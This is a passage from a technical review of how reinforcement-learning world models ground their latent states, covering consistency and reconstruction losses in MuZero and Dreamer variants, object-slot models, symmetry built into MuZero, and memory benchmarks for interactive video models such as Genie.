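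EfficientZero also shifts its training images by a few pixels and changes their brightness, which could have explained the gain. In a test on eight games, removing these image changes had mixed effects, while removing the consistency loss lowered the score in every game. In Pong, the full agent scored 19.8, compared with 13.9 without the image changes and −8.5 without the consistency loss.

Popovici added the consistency loss and the reconstruction loss separately to a MuZero agent, because removing one part from a complete agent doesn't show what that part does alone. The agent was trained on Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman with the same limit on interaction. The consistency loss improved performance in some games, the reconstruction loss did not, and results depended strongly on the weight of either loss. This is weak evidence because it covers only three games, but it suggests that part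 of EfficientZero's gain comes from combining its three changes. De Vries and colleagues had mixed results with similar penalties on small control tasks, which suggests that these losses help most when the observations are images and data is limited.

### New levels and new tasks

An agent that keeps only the information its training rewards depend on may do badly when the environment changes. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this with MuZero and three grounding objectives: reconstruction, a contrastive loss, and a self-predictive loss, which is a consistency loss whose targets come from an older copy of the network.

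Anand and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. They trained the agents for 30 million frames on a fixed number of levels per game, then tested them on unseen levels. A score of 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the worst, or close to the worst in games where scores can fall below the nominal minimum.

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
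|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero was worst in every row. With 10 levels, however, none of the three objectives made it perform well, because observations from 10 levels contain little information about what other levels look like. The ranking of the three objectives is uncertain because the results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs, and the runs with reconstruction on 500 levels ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

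Some of the benefit is faster learning rather than better generalisation. The grounded agents led even with unlimited levels, where training and test levels come from the same endless supply and agents hardly need to generalise. With 500 levels, they also led on the training levels, but by less than on the test levels. The contrastive loss raised the training score from 0.72 to 0.78 and the test score from 0.50 to 0.63. Anand and colleagues also compared agents with equal training scores and found that the grounded ones generally did better on new levels.

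This benefit also appeared without search. Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent with the same networks as MuZero but no tree search. It scored 0.36 on the test levels, 0.45 when it also learned a five-step model of rewards and values, and 0.54 with reconstruction added, slightly above plain MuZero's 0.50. For an agent with limited data, then, a grounded latent state can help as much as planning.

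The added losses gave little or no benefit when the task changed instead of the level. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns a set of manipulation tasks and then faces new ones with different reward functions. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded on 17.7% of attempts at new tasks, compared with 18.5% when reconstruction was added, 16.0% with the self-predictive loss and 12.5% with the contrastive loss. This is surprising because value-only training should do worst when the reward changes, as with the encoder that had discarded wall colour before the reward came to depend on it.

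Further training on the new tasks raised success to 76.7% for plain MuZero and 81.7% with reconstruction. When pretraining used only 10 tasks, the two losses on latent states lowered success. After further training, plain MuZero reached 94.1%, compared with 60.0% with the contrastive loss and 51.3% with the self-predictive one. Agents trained with either loss had already done worse than plain MuZero on the training tasks.

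Anand and colleagues suspect that the agent struggles mainly to discover what the new task rewards, and a better latent state doesn't provide that information. They also point out that the model learned from data collected for the old tasks. An accurate encoding of an object doesn't help much if the agent has rarely handled it in the way the new task requires.

### Dreamer without a decoder

Dreamer has the opposite problem to MuZero, because its decoder trains the latent states to represent everything on the screen in proportion to its area. Suppose a ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64×64 image, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Leaving out the ball, with an error of 1 on each of those four pixels, adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error. The loss penalizes a 3% error in the brightness of the whole image about as much, although only the missing ball affects play.

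One remedy is to weight the pixels differently. In their reconstruction loss for MuZero, Anand and colleagues add the largest single-pixel error to the mean error. A missing ball then adds about 1.001 to the loss instead of 0.001, while the brightness error still adds about 0.002. The term also gives a bright speck in the background as much weight as the ball.

The other remedy is to remove the decoder, but another training signal has to replace it. DreamerV2 lost most of its performance when Hafner and colleagues stopped the decoder's image loss from training its latent states. DreamerPro, a decoder-free version from 2022, compares differently shifted copies of each image. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Dreamer* that without the shifts, DreamerPro performed nearly as badly as a Dreamer with no loss on images.

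R2-Dreamer needs neither a decoder nor shifted images. A linear layer maps the latent state $z_t$ to a vector $u_t$ with as many features as the image encoder's output $x_t$. Over a batch of 1,024 time steps, $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ of $u_t$ and feature $j$ of $x_t$. The loss, adapted from a method called Barlow Twins, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2,\qquad \alpha=0.0005$$

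The first sum rewards a latent state from which every image feature can be predicted. The second sum discourages different features from carrying the same information. With two features that both track the ball's horizontal position exactly, all four correlations are 1 and the loss is 0.001. If one tracks the horizontal position and the other an unrelated vertical position, the loss is 0. If the image encoder collapses to a constant, all correlations are 0 and the loss is 2.

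Morihira and colleagues changed only this part of DreamerV3. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the new agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Training the new agent for a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for their own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the original, more heavily optimised code.

The difference in performance appeared when the objects that mattered for the task were tiny. Morihira and colleagues altered five control tasks, shrinking a ball to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer clearly beat all the other agents on these tasks. Its performance fell when they added random image shifts to its training, which fits their argument that shifts can destroy fine detail. One likely reason for R2-Dreamer's advantage is that its loss rescales every feature to the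 same variance, so a feature that tracks a few pixels counts as much as one that tracks the background.

The R2-Dreamer team designed the five tasks to expose the weakness their method addresses. They left two important cases, moving backgrounds and high-dimensional bodies such as the humanoid, for later work. R2-Dreamer's loss does not favour useful features over useless ones, so the latent state might track a moving background as closely as the ball. LeWM's latent states did drop moving distractors in Hegde and colleagues' robot tasks, but LeWM's loss favours features that are easy to predict, while R2-Dreamer's main term only requires the latent state to capture the current image's features.

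The new loss also does not specifically address drift. It applies to posterior latent states, which are computed using the current observation, and it leaves DreamerV3's one-step KL losses unchanged.

### Encodings that vary but omit the controlled object

A model can avoid collapse and still keep the wrong information. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* trained LeWM on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces on its own, and a red one moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to push the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

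LeWM's encodings varied as SIGReg requires, but the distances between them reflected only the white ball's position. Across pairs of frames, the rank correlation between latent distance and the distance between a ball's positions was 0.42 for the white ball and −0.01 for the red ball. The white ball's motion is easy to predict and provides all the variation that SIGReg needs, so the training loss can be low even if the encodings omit the red ball. The paper calls such an encoder lazy. The red ball's position may still be encoded along a direction with very small values, where a probe could find it. LeWM's planner would fail either way, because it ranks plans by latent distance.

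The proposed remedy is to train a small network, not used in planning, to predict the positions and sizes of the relevant objects from both encoded and unrolled latent states. Since identical balls have no natural order, the target is the sum of cosines and sines of each object's coordinates at several frequencies. Summing the coordinates themselves would give balls at 2 and 8 the same target as balls at 4 and 6, whereas the cosines at a frequency of 0.5 add up to −0.11 for the first pair and −1.41 for the second.

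| Task | LeWM | With the extra target |
|---|---|---|
| One free ball, goal 4 steps away | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| One free ball, goal 8 steps away | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Six free balls, goal 4 steps away | 1.9% | 67.2% |
| PushT | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| TwoRoom | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Cube (robot arm) | 66.4% | 70.0% |

With one free ball, the correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, while the correlation for the white ball fell to 0.33. The large gains in the ball scenes therefore came from better representing the object that the agent controls, although the representation of the other object got worse. On the standard tasks, where LeWM already planned well, the gains were 2 to 5 percentage points.

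The extra target uses true object positions from the simulator, so the model trained with it doesn't learn from observations alone, and someone has already decided which variables matter. The paper suggests that an object detector could supply the positions in real scenes but doesn't test this. Still, the experiment shows that next-latent prediction with SIGReg can omit a variable that every successful plan needs.

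### Decoded states and returns in the same games

A grounding objective can affect decodability, dynamic consistency and return quite differently. Ye and colleagues froze EfficientZero agents trained with and without the consistency loss, then trained a decoder for each. Both decoders reproduced the screen well from encodings, but only the decoder for the agent with the consistency loss produced recognisable screens from unrolled latent states.

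So the loss improved decoding only a little from encodings but a lot from rollouts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the encoder's outputs and the dynamics function's. Their description suggests that the decoders were trained only on encodings. If so, the rollouts of the agent without the loss may still have represented the ball and paddle in different latent coordinates, which a decoder trained on unrolled latent states could reveal.

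Anand and colleagues made a similar comparison in Procgen, using a decoder that couldn't influence plain MuZero's latent states. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the decoder recovered the character's exact position from plain MuZero's latent states only at the current step. With the reconstruction loss, it could still recover the position five steps into a rollout. They were surprised that plain MuZero lost this information, because the character's position affects rewards, so according to value-equivalence theory, value-based training should preserve it.

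Yet the clearer rollouts didn't improve play in Chaser. These are test scores after training on 500 levels:

| Game | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Plunder | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Climber | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Dodgeball | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Fruitbot | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

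The two losses on latent states worked in Chaser and Plunder, where reconstruction failed. In Dodgeball, they hurt performance badly, while reconstruction hurt it only slightly. Scores on the training levels follow the same pattern in these three games, so the objectives affected how well the agents learned to play, not just how well they handled new levels. Nobody has explained the reversal in Dodgeball. One possible cause is a feature that is easy to predict but useless for play. Another is a badly chosen loss weight, since Anand and colleagues used the same weights for every game.

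Planning with an ungrounded model can hurt performance, as it did in the game Fruitbot. The Q-learning agent without search scored 0.69, more than twice as much as MuZero. Anand and colleagues believe that in games like this, errors in MuZero's model accumulate during planning. Reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57, which supports that explanation. However, the best score, 0.75, came from a Q-learning agent that used a learned model and the reconstruction loss but did not search.

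## Latent states built from objects and other known structure

A grounding objective can make a latent state carry more information about the environment, but it doesn't determine what each number in the state means. Finding that out still requires training a probe or a decoder afterwards. Some researchers instead design the latent state so that part of its meaning is known before training. The most common design gives each object its own vector, called a slot. In Pong, the latent state would be three vectors, one for the ball and one for each paddle.

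### C-SWM and its ranking scores

Much of this work goes back to C-SWM, which Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*. A convolutional network turns the image into $K$ maps, each meant to mark the location of one object. A second network, with the same weights for every object, turns each map into a slot $z_{t,i}$. The dynamics model then predicts each slot from its own contents, the action applied to it, and messages from the other slots:

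$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{edge}(z_{t,i},z_{t,j}),\qquad \hat z_{t+1,j}=z_{t,j}+\mathrm{node}\Big(z_{t,j},\,a_{t,j},\,\sum_{i\neq j}m_{ij}\Big)$$

Both functions are small networks. If the agent pushes a block towards an occupied square, the message from the neighbouring block's slot has to cancel the move. C-SWM trains with a contrastive loss on the slots.

Kipf and colleagues tested whether the predicted latent state was closer to the encoding of the real outcome than to a set of other encodings. In a grid world of coloured shapes, it was closer 99.9% of the time after ten steps. This fell to 89.7% without the messages between objects and to 24.1% with one undivided vector. Dividing the latent state into objects didn't help in Pong, where a single slot did slightly better than three and much better than five.

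This ranking score doesn't test whether each slot holds one object. Collu, Majellaro and colleagues (2024) criticise C-SWM's encoder in *Slot Structured World Models* for failing to separate objects. In their tests, one C-SWM configuration scored 100% at every horizon although its encoder didn't assign each object to a single slot. Its successive latent states were only about 0.00001 apart, but it could still score perfectly because the ranking depends only on which encoding is nearest.

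C-SWM also can't separate identical objects, and its input must specify which object an action applies to. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) trained a policy on a similar graph model and notes that in complex environments the model must infer this itself.

### From slot attention to an action

Most newer models use slot attention, in which the slots compete for parts of the image. Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, combine it with Dreamer's way of learning behaviour. An image network first computes a feature vector $v_l$ for each location $l$. A learned score $s_{nl}$ measures how well slot $n$ fits that location, and then

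$$A_{nl}=\frac{\exp(s_{nl})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{ml})},\qquad \text{input to slot } n=\sum_{l}\frac{A_{nl}}{\sum_{l'}A_{nl'}}\,v_l$$

The first equation divides each location among the slots, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. For example, if two slots score 3 and 1 at the ball's location, they get 88% and 12% of it. The second equation averages the features in each slot's share, and a recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The slots for each new frame start from the previous frame's slots, which helps each slot follow the same object.

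These equations don't define objects. The slots specialise because SOLD's decoder draws a separate image and mask from each slot and combines them into the full frame, and a compact part of the scene is easier to draw from one small vector. In SOLD's pictures, most slots hold one object, but the robot is split across three. On a cart-and-pole task, one slot holds the cart, the pole and their shadow, so reading the pole's angle would still require a probe.

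SOLD's dynamics model alternates between attention over each slot's own past and attention across all slots at the same time step. During training, the model runs on its own predictions for several steps, and its loss compares the predicted slots and the decoded images with the real ones. MuZero's and Dreamer's losses lack this multi-step comparison of latent states. The actor attends to the whole history of slots and trains on imagined rollouts of 15 steps.

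Planners can also use slots. *Slot-MPC* (2026) searches over actions in a slot-based model, starting from actions proposed by a policy that imitates expert demonstrations. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses slots in a tree search like MuZero's.

### Returns with and without objects

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight tasks in which a robot arm has to reach, push or pick up the right object. In four tasks, the target is red, or the reddest object present. In the other four, the target is the odd one out, so the agent has to compare the objects. The table gives average success rates over three training runs per task.

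| Target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD with an ordinary image encoder | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or reddest object | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% | 89.4% |
| Odd one out | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 74.6% |

Slots seem to help with comparing objects more than with handling them. DreamerV3 was better than SOLD at pushing the red block (97.1% to 82.8%) and picking it up (96.7% to 85.8%). Comparing SOLD with the version that has an ordinary encoder exaggerates the benefit of slots, because that version gives the attention layers only one vector per frame and does much worse than DreamerV3. The comparison with DreamerV3 is fairer, and SOLD is still far ahead on the odd-one-out tasks.

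Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) get their objects from a person instead, in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The user marks the important objects in a handful of frames, typically 6 to 12. A pretrained video-segmentation network then follows these objects and outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. Their agent, OC-STORM, adds these vectors to STORM, a Dreamer-like agent with a transformer, and they also tried the same addition with DreamerV3. These are mean scores on Atari 100k as a percentage of human performance:

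| Agent | All 26 games | 13 games with reliably detected objects | Other 13 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6% | 144.0% | 69.2% |
| DreamerV3 with object vectors | 119.4% | 160.8% | 78.0% |
| STORM | 114.2% | 147.7% | 80.8% |
| OC-STORM | 134.8% | 186.2% | 83.4% |

OC-STORM's advantage is narrower than the mean scores suggest. One game, Krull, accounts for more than half of its gain over STORM, and the median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. DreamerV3's gain from object vectors doesn't depend on Krull. In Hero, adding them nearly halved the score of both agents. Zhang and colleagues also saw faster learning in most boss fights of Hollow Knight, a game with much busier graphics. STORM's reconstructions of that game showed the background accurately but left out the player and the boss.

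OC-STORM needs an ordinary encoding of the whole screen alongside the objects, because its object vectors represent walls and open space poorly, so a person who inspects only the object vectors sees only part of what the policy uses. Other environments don't divide into objects. *DDP-WM* (2026) gives soft bodies and granular materials as examples. *World Models* adds that the computation needed to model interactions grows with the square of the number of objects (10 objects form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950).

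### How well slots separate objects

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, measured object discovery and planning together. For object discovery, they used two scores that compare the slots' masks with the objects' true outlines. FG-ARI measures how well the slots group pixels of the same object and separate pixels of different objects, ignoring the background. mBO finds the slot mask that best overlaps each true object, then averages that overlap over objects. They computed both scores over whole videos, so a slot that switched to another object lowered the scores.

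They saved a slot encoder at several points during training, fitted the same type of dynamics model to each version, and planned on PushT. Success correlated strongly with both scores (0.96 and 0.94), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the gains levelled off much earlier. The correlation doesn't prove that cleaner slots caused the better plans, since longer training may also help the encoder represent positions more precisely.

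An agent can also plan well when its slots don't match individual objects, so a high success rate doesn't show that they do. C-JEPA, an earlier model, used slots that split objects up and mixed them with the background, yet it succeeded on 85.3% of PushT attempts. It also received the pusher's true position and was trained to predict hidden slots from the rest. Without these two aids, its slots gave a success rate of 74.7%, while the better slots gave 84.7%.

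Object structure was also not the main reason the slot model coped with altered scenes. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, the slot model did best and LeWM's performance collapsed. But performance fell only moderately for DINO-WM, which has no slots and predicts the features of a pretrained image network similar to the slot model's. All three models failed when an object's shape changed. In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also hoped that object structure would help a model generalise to new combinations. According to Nazirjonov and colleagues, *Dyn-O* measured only how accurate the rollouts looked on new Procgen levels, not how well an agent could act on them.

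### Symmetry built into MuZero

Structure can also describe how a latent state changes when the scene changes. In a maze seen from above, turning the map by 90 degrees changes nothing essential, and the right move turns with it. An ordinary MuZero has to learn this from examples. Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023), in *Equivariant MuZero*, build it into the networks. Their encoder applies one network $c$ to the map $X$ and to its three rotations:

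$$z=\big(c(X),\;c(RX),\;c(R^2X),\;c(R^3X)\big)$$

where $R$ is a quarter turn. If the map itself turns, the input to the first position becomes $RX$, the second becomes $R^2X$, and so on. The latent state then contains the same four arrays, each moved along by one place. The dynamics function preserves this arrangement. The reward and value networks read the sum of the arrays, which doesn't depend on their order, and the policy network rotates its action probabilities to match.

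Deac and colleagues prove that the tree search preserves the symmetry. Every action in the rotated maze has the same prior, reward and value as the corresponding action in the original, so the selection rule builds the same tree with rotated actions. After training on only five small Minipacman mazes, the agent earned the same average reward on rotated copies as on the originals, while ordinary MuZero did significantly worse on them. The advantage shrank when all agents had at least 20 times as many mazes. Replacing the symmetric encoder with an ordinary one removed the benefit, but replacing the policy network made little difference. A version with an ordinary policy network also beat MuZero in Chaser.

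We know from the design exactly how the latent state responds to a rotation, but not where the state stores information about the ghosts. With this design, an agent that misjudges one maze will also misjudge its three rotations in the same way. The design's assumption of rotational symmetry would be false in a game with gravity, because turning the screen upside down changes what happens next.

### Named concepts and explicit rules

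In a concept-based world model, some coordinates of the latent state represent variables that people have named, such as "the ghost is edible", and are trained on labelled examples. If the policy takes only these coordinates as input, a person can change one and see how the action changes. But a labelled coordinate can also carry other information. Suppose the coordinate is a probability, and any value above 0.5 counts as "edible". Training on reward could lead the network to output 0.9 for a nearby edible ghost and 0.7 for a distant one, and the policy's action could then depend on the ghost's distance as well as on whether it is edible.

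Symbolic and programmatic models replace the dynamics network with rules or code, such as "if the ball touches the paddle, reverse its horizontal speed". Each variable has a name, and researchers can trace a wrong prediction to a particular rule. The model can still be wrong, for instance if it has no rule for a ball that hits the paddle's edge. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that comes close to this design. The agent represents a game with explicit statistical models of objects, and adds or removes components as it plays. It describes motion with piecewise linear rules, for example one simple equation for free flight and another for a bounce. It plans with trajectories generated from these rules.

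### Testing whether a slot means what it seems to mean

Pictures of slots show that a decoder can draw one object from one vector, but the vector may also contain other information, and the policy may not use it as a person would expect. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) observes that work on object-based models usually aims to improve prediction or planning, and less often examines how the latent structure changes during physical events.

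*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) tests DLPWM, a model that describes each object by a "particle" with separate numbers for its position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. DLPWM reconstructed images at least as well as DreamerV3 by a perceptual measure, and its predictions were about as accurate. But policies trained on its latent states learned only to reach a cube and struggled to lift it, and they received less reward than DreamerV3.

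To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues tracked the object's particle around 39 moments when the robot arm touched the object. The particle should change after contact, because the object moves, but its position, size and appearance values already changed in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close. This is direct evidence that information about the arm leaked into the object's slot, or at least that the arm disturbed the encoder, perhaps by blocking the camera's view. The frames before contact are a good test because slots must exchange information when objects interact, so a leak is clear only when the objects aren't interacting. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the disturbance causes the poor lifting, but they haven't tested a remedy.

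The evidence from OC-STORM is less specific. Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw the screen of the game Boxing from the vectors of the two boxers, and the boxers appeared in the right places and poses, so the two vectors together contain both positions. But the decoder always received both vectors, so the test can't show whether one boxer's vector also describes the other boxer. A probe trained to predict the black boxer's position from only the white boxer's vector would measure this.

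Mosbach and colleagues use example images to show how SOLD handles occlusion. In one rollout, SOLD keeps predicting a red target accurately after other objects have hidden it. In another example, the actor's attention goes back 15 steps to the last slot in which the goal was visible. If the actor relies on that old slot, someone who inspected only the current slots could wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten the goal. A probe for the object's true position during the hidden frames could show whether the agent still keeps track of it, which FG-ARI can't do because a hidden object has no pixels to score.

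SOLD's slots can also fail when training changes what the agent sees. Mosbach and colleagues first trained the encoder on random behaviour, in which the arm rarely lifts a block. When they froze that encoder, lifted blocks dissolved in the decoded images, and in one case a blue block merged with blue parts of the robot. Training the encoder further along with the agent fixed this in their examples.

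Editing a slot is the most informative test, but these studies only come close to it. Kipf and colleagues held the other blocks still, moved one block through all its positions, and plotted the predicted transitions. Their model, C-SWM, correctly predicted no movement where another block was in the way, but it had no policy, so they had no chosen actions to check. Zhang and colleagues replaced object vectors with zeros at random, and agents in Boxing and Pong did worse the more often this happened. Those agents had trained with the same random zeroing, though, and a lower score shows only that the vectors are useful, not what each one represents.

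A sharper test would replace only one block's slot in SOLD, using the slot from a frame where that block is 5 cm further left. In the decoded rollout, only that block should be displaced until something touches it. If the block is the target, the arm should reach 5 cm further left. If it is a distractor, the arm's path should stay the same unless the block is now in the way.

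## How large interactive video models keep simulated state consistent

SOLD can predict a hidden object because its network uses slots from earlier frames. Interactive video models also use earlier frames, on a much larger scale. A user presses a key or moves the camera, and the model generates the next frame of a world that may have started from one sentence of text. Such a world often has no real environment to compare it with, but people can still check whether it stays consistent with earlier frames, responds to commands and follows the laws of physics.

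### Frames in place of a stored state

The model generates each frame from the recent frames and actions:

$$\hat o_{t+1}\sim p\big(o_{t+1}\mid \hat o_{t-n+1},\dots,\hat o_t,\;a_{t-n+1},\dots,a_t\big)$$

The new frame then becomes part of the input for the next one. The number $n$ is the length of the model's context, the stretch of history it can use. An ordinary video game stores a door's position as a variable and keeps it whether or not the player is looking. A video model simulates everything itself, and Google's *Ask a Techspert* says that no game engine runs in the background.

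Dreamer has a recurrent memory, which, as Oh notes, can keep information that the current observation doesn't show. Many video models are transformers and have no such memory. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, point out that a transformer carries no state from one step to the next, but rereads the history at each step. Its latent states therefore depend entirely on the history it can read.

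Suppose the model's context holds 240 frames, or 10 seconds of video at 24 frames per second. A player passes a red door, looks away for 12 seconds and turns back. The door is no longer in any frame in the context, so the model has to generate something likely for that wall, perhaps a blue door or a window.

Training does little to keep the simulated state consistent. According to *Programmable World Model* (2026), the usual pixel loss rewards plausible frames but doesn't explicitly require a lasting state. For example, if a door is blue in the first frame and red in a later one, the later frame still looks plausible to anyone who didn't see the first.

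### From GameNGen to Genie 4

The first widely known systems each imitated a single game. GameNGen, a Google research project, generated the shooter Doom in real time at low resolution. heise online's *Genie 3* reports that GameNGen lost track of off-screen enemies and the player's ammunition after a few seconds. DIAMOND, one of the two simulators that Zhang probed, likewise generated Atari games.

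Oasis, by the companies Decart and Etched, imitated Minecraft. Willison (2024) found that it produced a completely new world whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. He describes each frame as depending on the previous one, so a frame of plain sky may leave the model with nothing to rebuild the landscape from.

Google DeepMind's Genie models are more general and create worlds from text or images. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2, from December 2024, had a memory of about 10 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced a successor that runs at 24 frames per second and stays largely consistent for several minutes. However, they say its memory reaches back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames. They also list limitations, including a narrow range of actions, poor modelling of several independent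 agents, and inaccurate depictions of real places.

Public versions had stricter limits. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January with a cap of 60 seconds per world. Rivas and colleagues warned that characters can be hard to control and that worlds don't always follow real physics. TechSpot later reported from a Google talk that the first release of Genie 3 kept a world consistent for only a few seconds, and the current one for about a minute. TechSpot's account is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, so the published durations probably describe what the model achieves under good conditions.

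Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026, as a preview for selected testers. The Indian Express reports in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* that it stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. On its *Genie 4* page, Google DeepMind says the model supports a few minutes of interaction, but acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex text edits, or when the user moves around the scene.

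Genie 4's competitors include Runway's GWM Worlds 2, LingBot-World v2 and Happy Oyster. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) introduces another competitor and compares it with Genie 3, LingBot-World v2 and Happy Oyster in 280 test cases, some of which test spatial memory. Three annotators choose the better of two videos. These choices rank the models but don't measure how far any of them departs from a correct scene.

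### Lost objects, frozen events and ignored commands

The simplest failure is a door that changes colour when nothing has happened to it. Keeping track of a door that the user has just opened is harder. *WorldFoundry* (2026) observes that a model can redraw a familiar view without showing that an opened door stayed open or that a moved object stayed where the user put it. If the context contains 200 frames of the closed door and 10 of the open one, a model that copies the typical appearance of the place will draw the door closed again.

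Interactive video models can easily lose track of counts. When a game shows the score on screen, the model can copy the number from frame to frame. One badly drawn digit then changes the score permanently, because the model has no other record to correct it. The model can track a number that isn't on screen, such as the arrows in a closed bag, only while its context includes every event that changed the number.

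Simulated events can also stop while off camera. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (June 2026) tested whether processes continue while the camera points elsewhere, and found failures across model families and control methods. A check for unchanged appearance would miss such a failure. For example, it would pass a burning candle that is exactly as tall after the user has looked away for half a minute.

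Commands can fail even when the picture has no visible flaw. *StrideWorld* (2026) explains that some models accept key presses of unspecified length, while others measure camera movement relative to the depth of the scene. The same command therefore moves the camera by different amounts in different models. An agent that learned to cross a room in ten steps in one model might stop halfway or walk into the wall in another.

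Physical errors are the hardest to see. Brodjian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that video generators predict motion accurately within the range of their training data but extrapolate poorly. A model trained on slow collisions between balls could render a fast collision with convincing light, shadows and sound but show the balls moving apart at the wrong speeds.

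### Longer context, retrieval and explicit memory

The most direct way to keep a model from losing a door is to give it a longer context, but the model still has to generate frames in real time. At 24 frames per second, it has about 42 milliseconds for each one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3's history grows with every frame, and that the model has to find the relevant part of it several times a second. If a model compared each new frame with every earlier one, two minutes of memory would need twice as many comparisons per frame as one minute.

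Retrieval avoids most of this work by storing all past frames outside the context and bringing back a few that seem relevant. *Echo-Memory* (2026) lists the usual criteria: how much the old camera view overlaps the new one, the scene's geometry, the identity of the objects in it, and closeness in time. When the player turns back to the wall, overlap of camera views brings back the frame with the red door, even if it is five minutes old. But if the user has since opened the door, or a cat has walked through it, that frame shows an outdated scene. The method also requires the camera's position, so errors in following commands can make it fetch the wrong frames.

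Methods with explicit 3D memory, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, store the scene as a spatial representation that a program can render from any viewpoint, so a wall stays in place however long the user looks away. Parker-Holder and Fruchter didn't use one in Genie 3, and they argue that worlds created frame by frame are far more dynamic. A stored map of surfaces preserves the layout but doesn't contain rules for how things change, such as how a candle gets shorter as it burns.

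Several systems therefore try to simulate what happens out of view. *World Observer* (2026) reviews three approaches and finds a weakness in each. Models that generate the unseen part can drift towards something plausible but wrong. Memory can't supply events that no frame recorded. Explicit simulation of hidden objects needs a structured description of each one. *World Observer* instead generates a panoramic video alongside the user's view, which covers the surroundings the user can't see. The model then has to generate a larger picture rather than remember what is out of view, and errors can still accumulate in that picture.

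*Programmable World Model* departs furthest from pure video. A small conventional engine stores and updates the official state, and the video model only draws it. An opened door stays open because the engine stores its state in a variable. But somebody has to specify in advance what the engine tracks, which loses part of the appeal of a model that learns a world from footage.

Another remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, which also made the PushT models' long rollouts more accurate. For video, this should mainly keep the picture from degrading, but it can't bring back a door that no frame in the context shows.

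### Benchmarks for memory and control

Common measures of video quality compare images or the statistics of whole clips. *Echo-Memory* calls them useful health checks but notes that they don't directly measure whether a place looks the same on a second visit. Newer benchmarks test this by moving the camera away and bringing it back.

*SceneMemBench* (November 2026) uses four kinds of camera movement that return to something already shown. In a reversed rotation, the camera turns away and then back, and in a full rotation it turns 360 degrees. Both end on an earlier view, so the model could in principle copy an old frame. In the other two, the camera moves forward and looks back, or visits a new viewpoint, and the model has to draw previously seen objects from a new angle. This requires some representation of their shape and position.

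The benchmark also runs two versions of each test. In one, the model receives a correct history and generates only the short final stretch. In the other, it starts from a single view and generates the whole excursion. If a model does well only with the correct history, it can use old frames, but its own errors or its poor response to the camera commands make the result worse when it generates the whole excursion. The gap between the two results measures this effect only roughly, because the two versions compare the final frames with different references.

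*R2M-Bench* (2026) addresses a flaw in simple similarity scores, which can be high just because every place looks alike. For example, a model that draws the same grey corridor in every direction might score 0.95 for two views of the same place, but it would score just as high for views of different places. A model that draws a varied town might score 0.80 for the same place and 0.40 for different ones. The first model scores higher on revisits even though it has no useful memory. *R2M-Bench* therefore tests whether a revisited view matches its original better than comparable views from elsewhere in the same video. It applies this test to seven models, using 100 scenes with three routes through each.

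| Test | What happens in it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldMemBench* (October 2026) | The camera leaves and returns several times; separate checklists cover events that change the scene | None of nine models leads in all four dimensions; memory gets worse with each return |
| *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (June 2026) | The camera leaves while the scene should keep changing | LingBot-World scores 0.874 for spatial and 0.719 for state consistency, the best of the controllable models |
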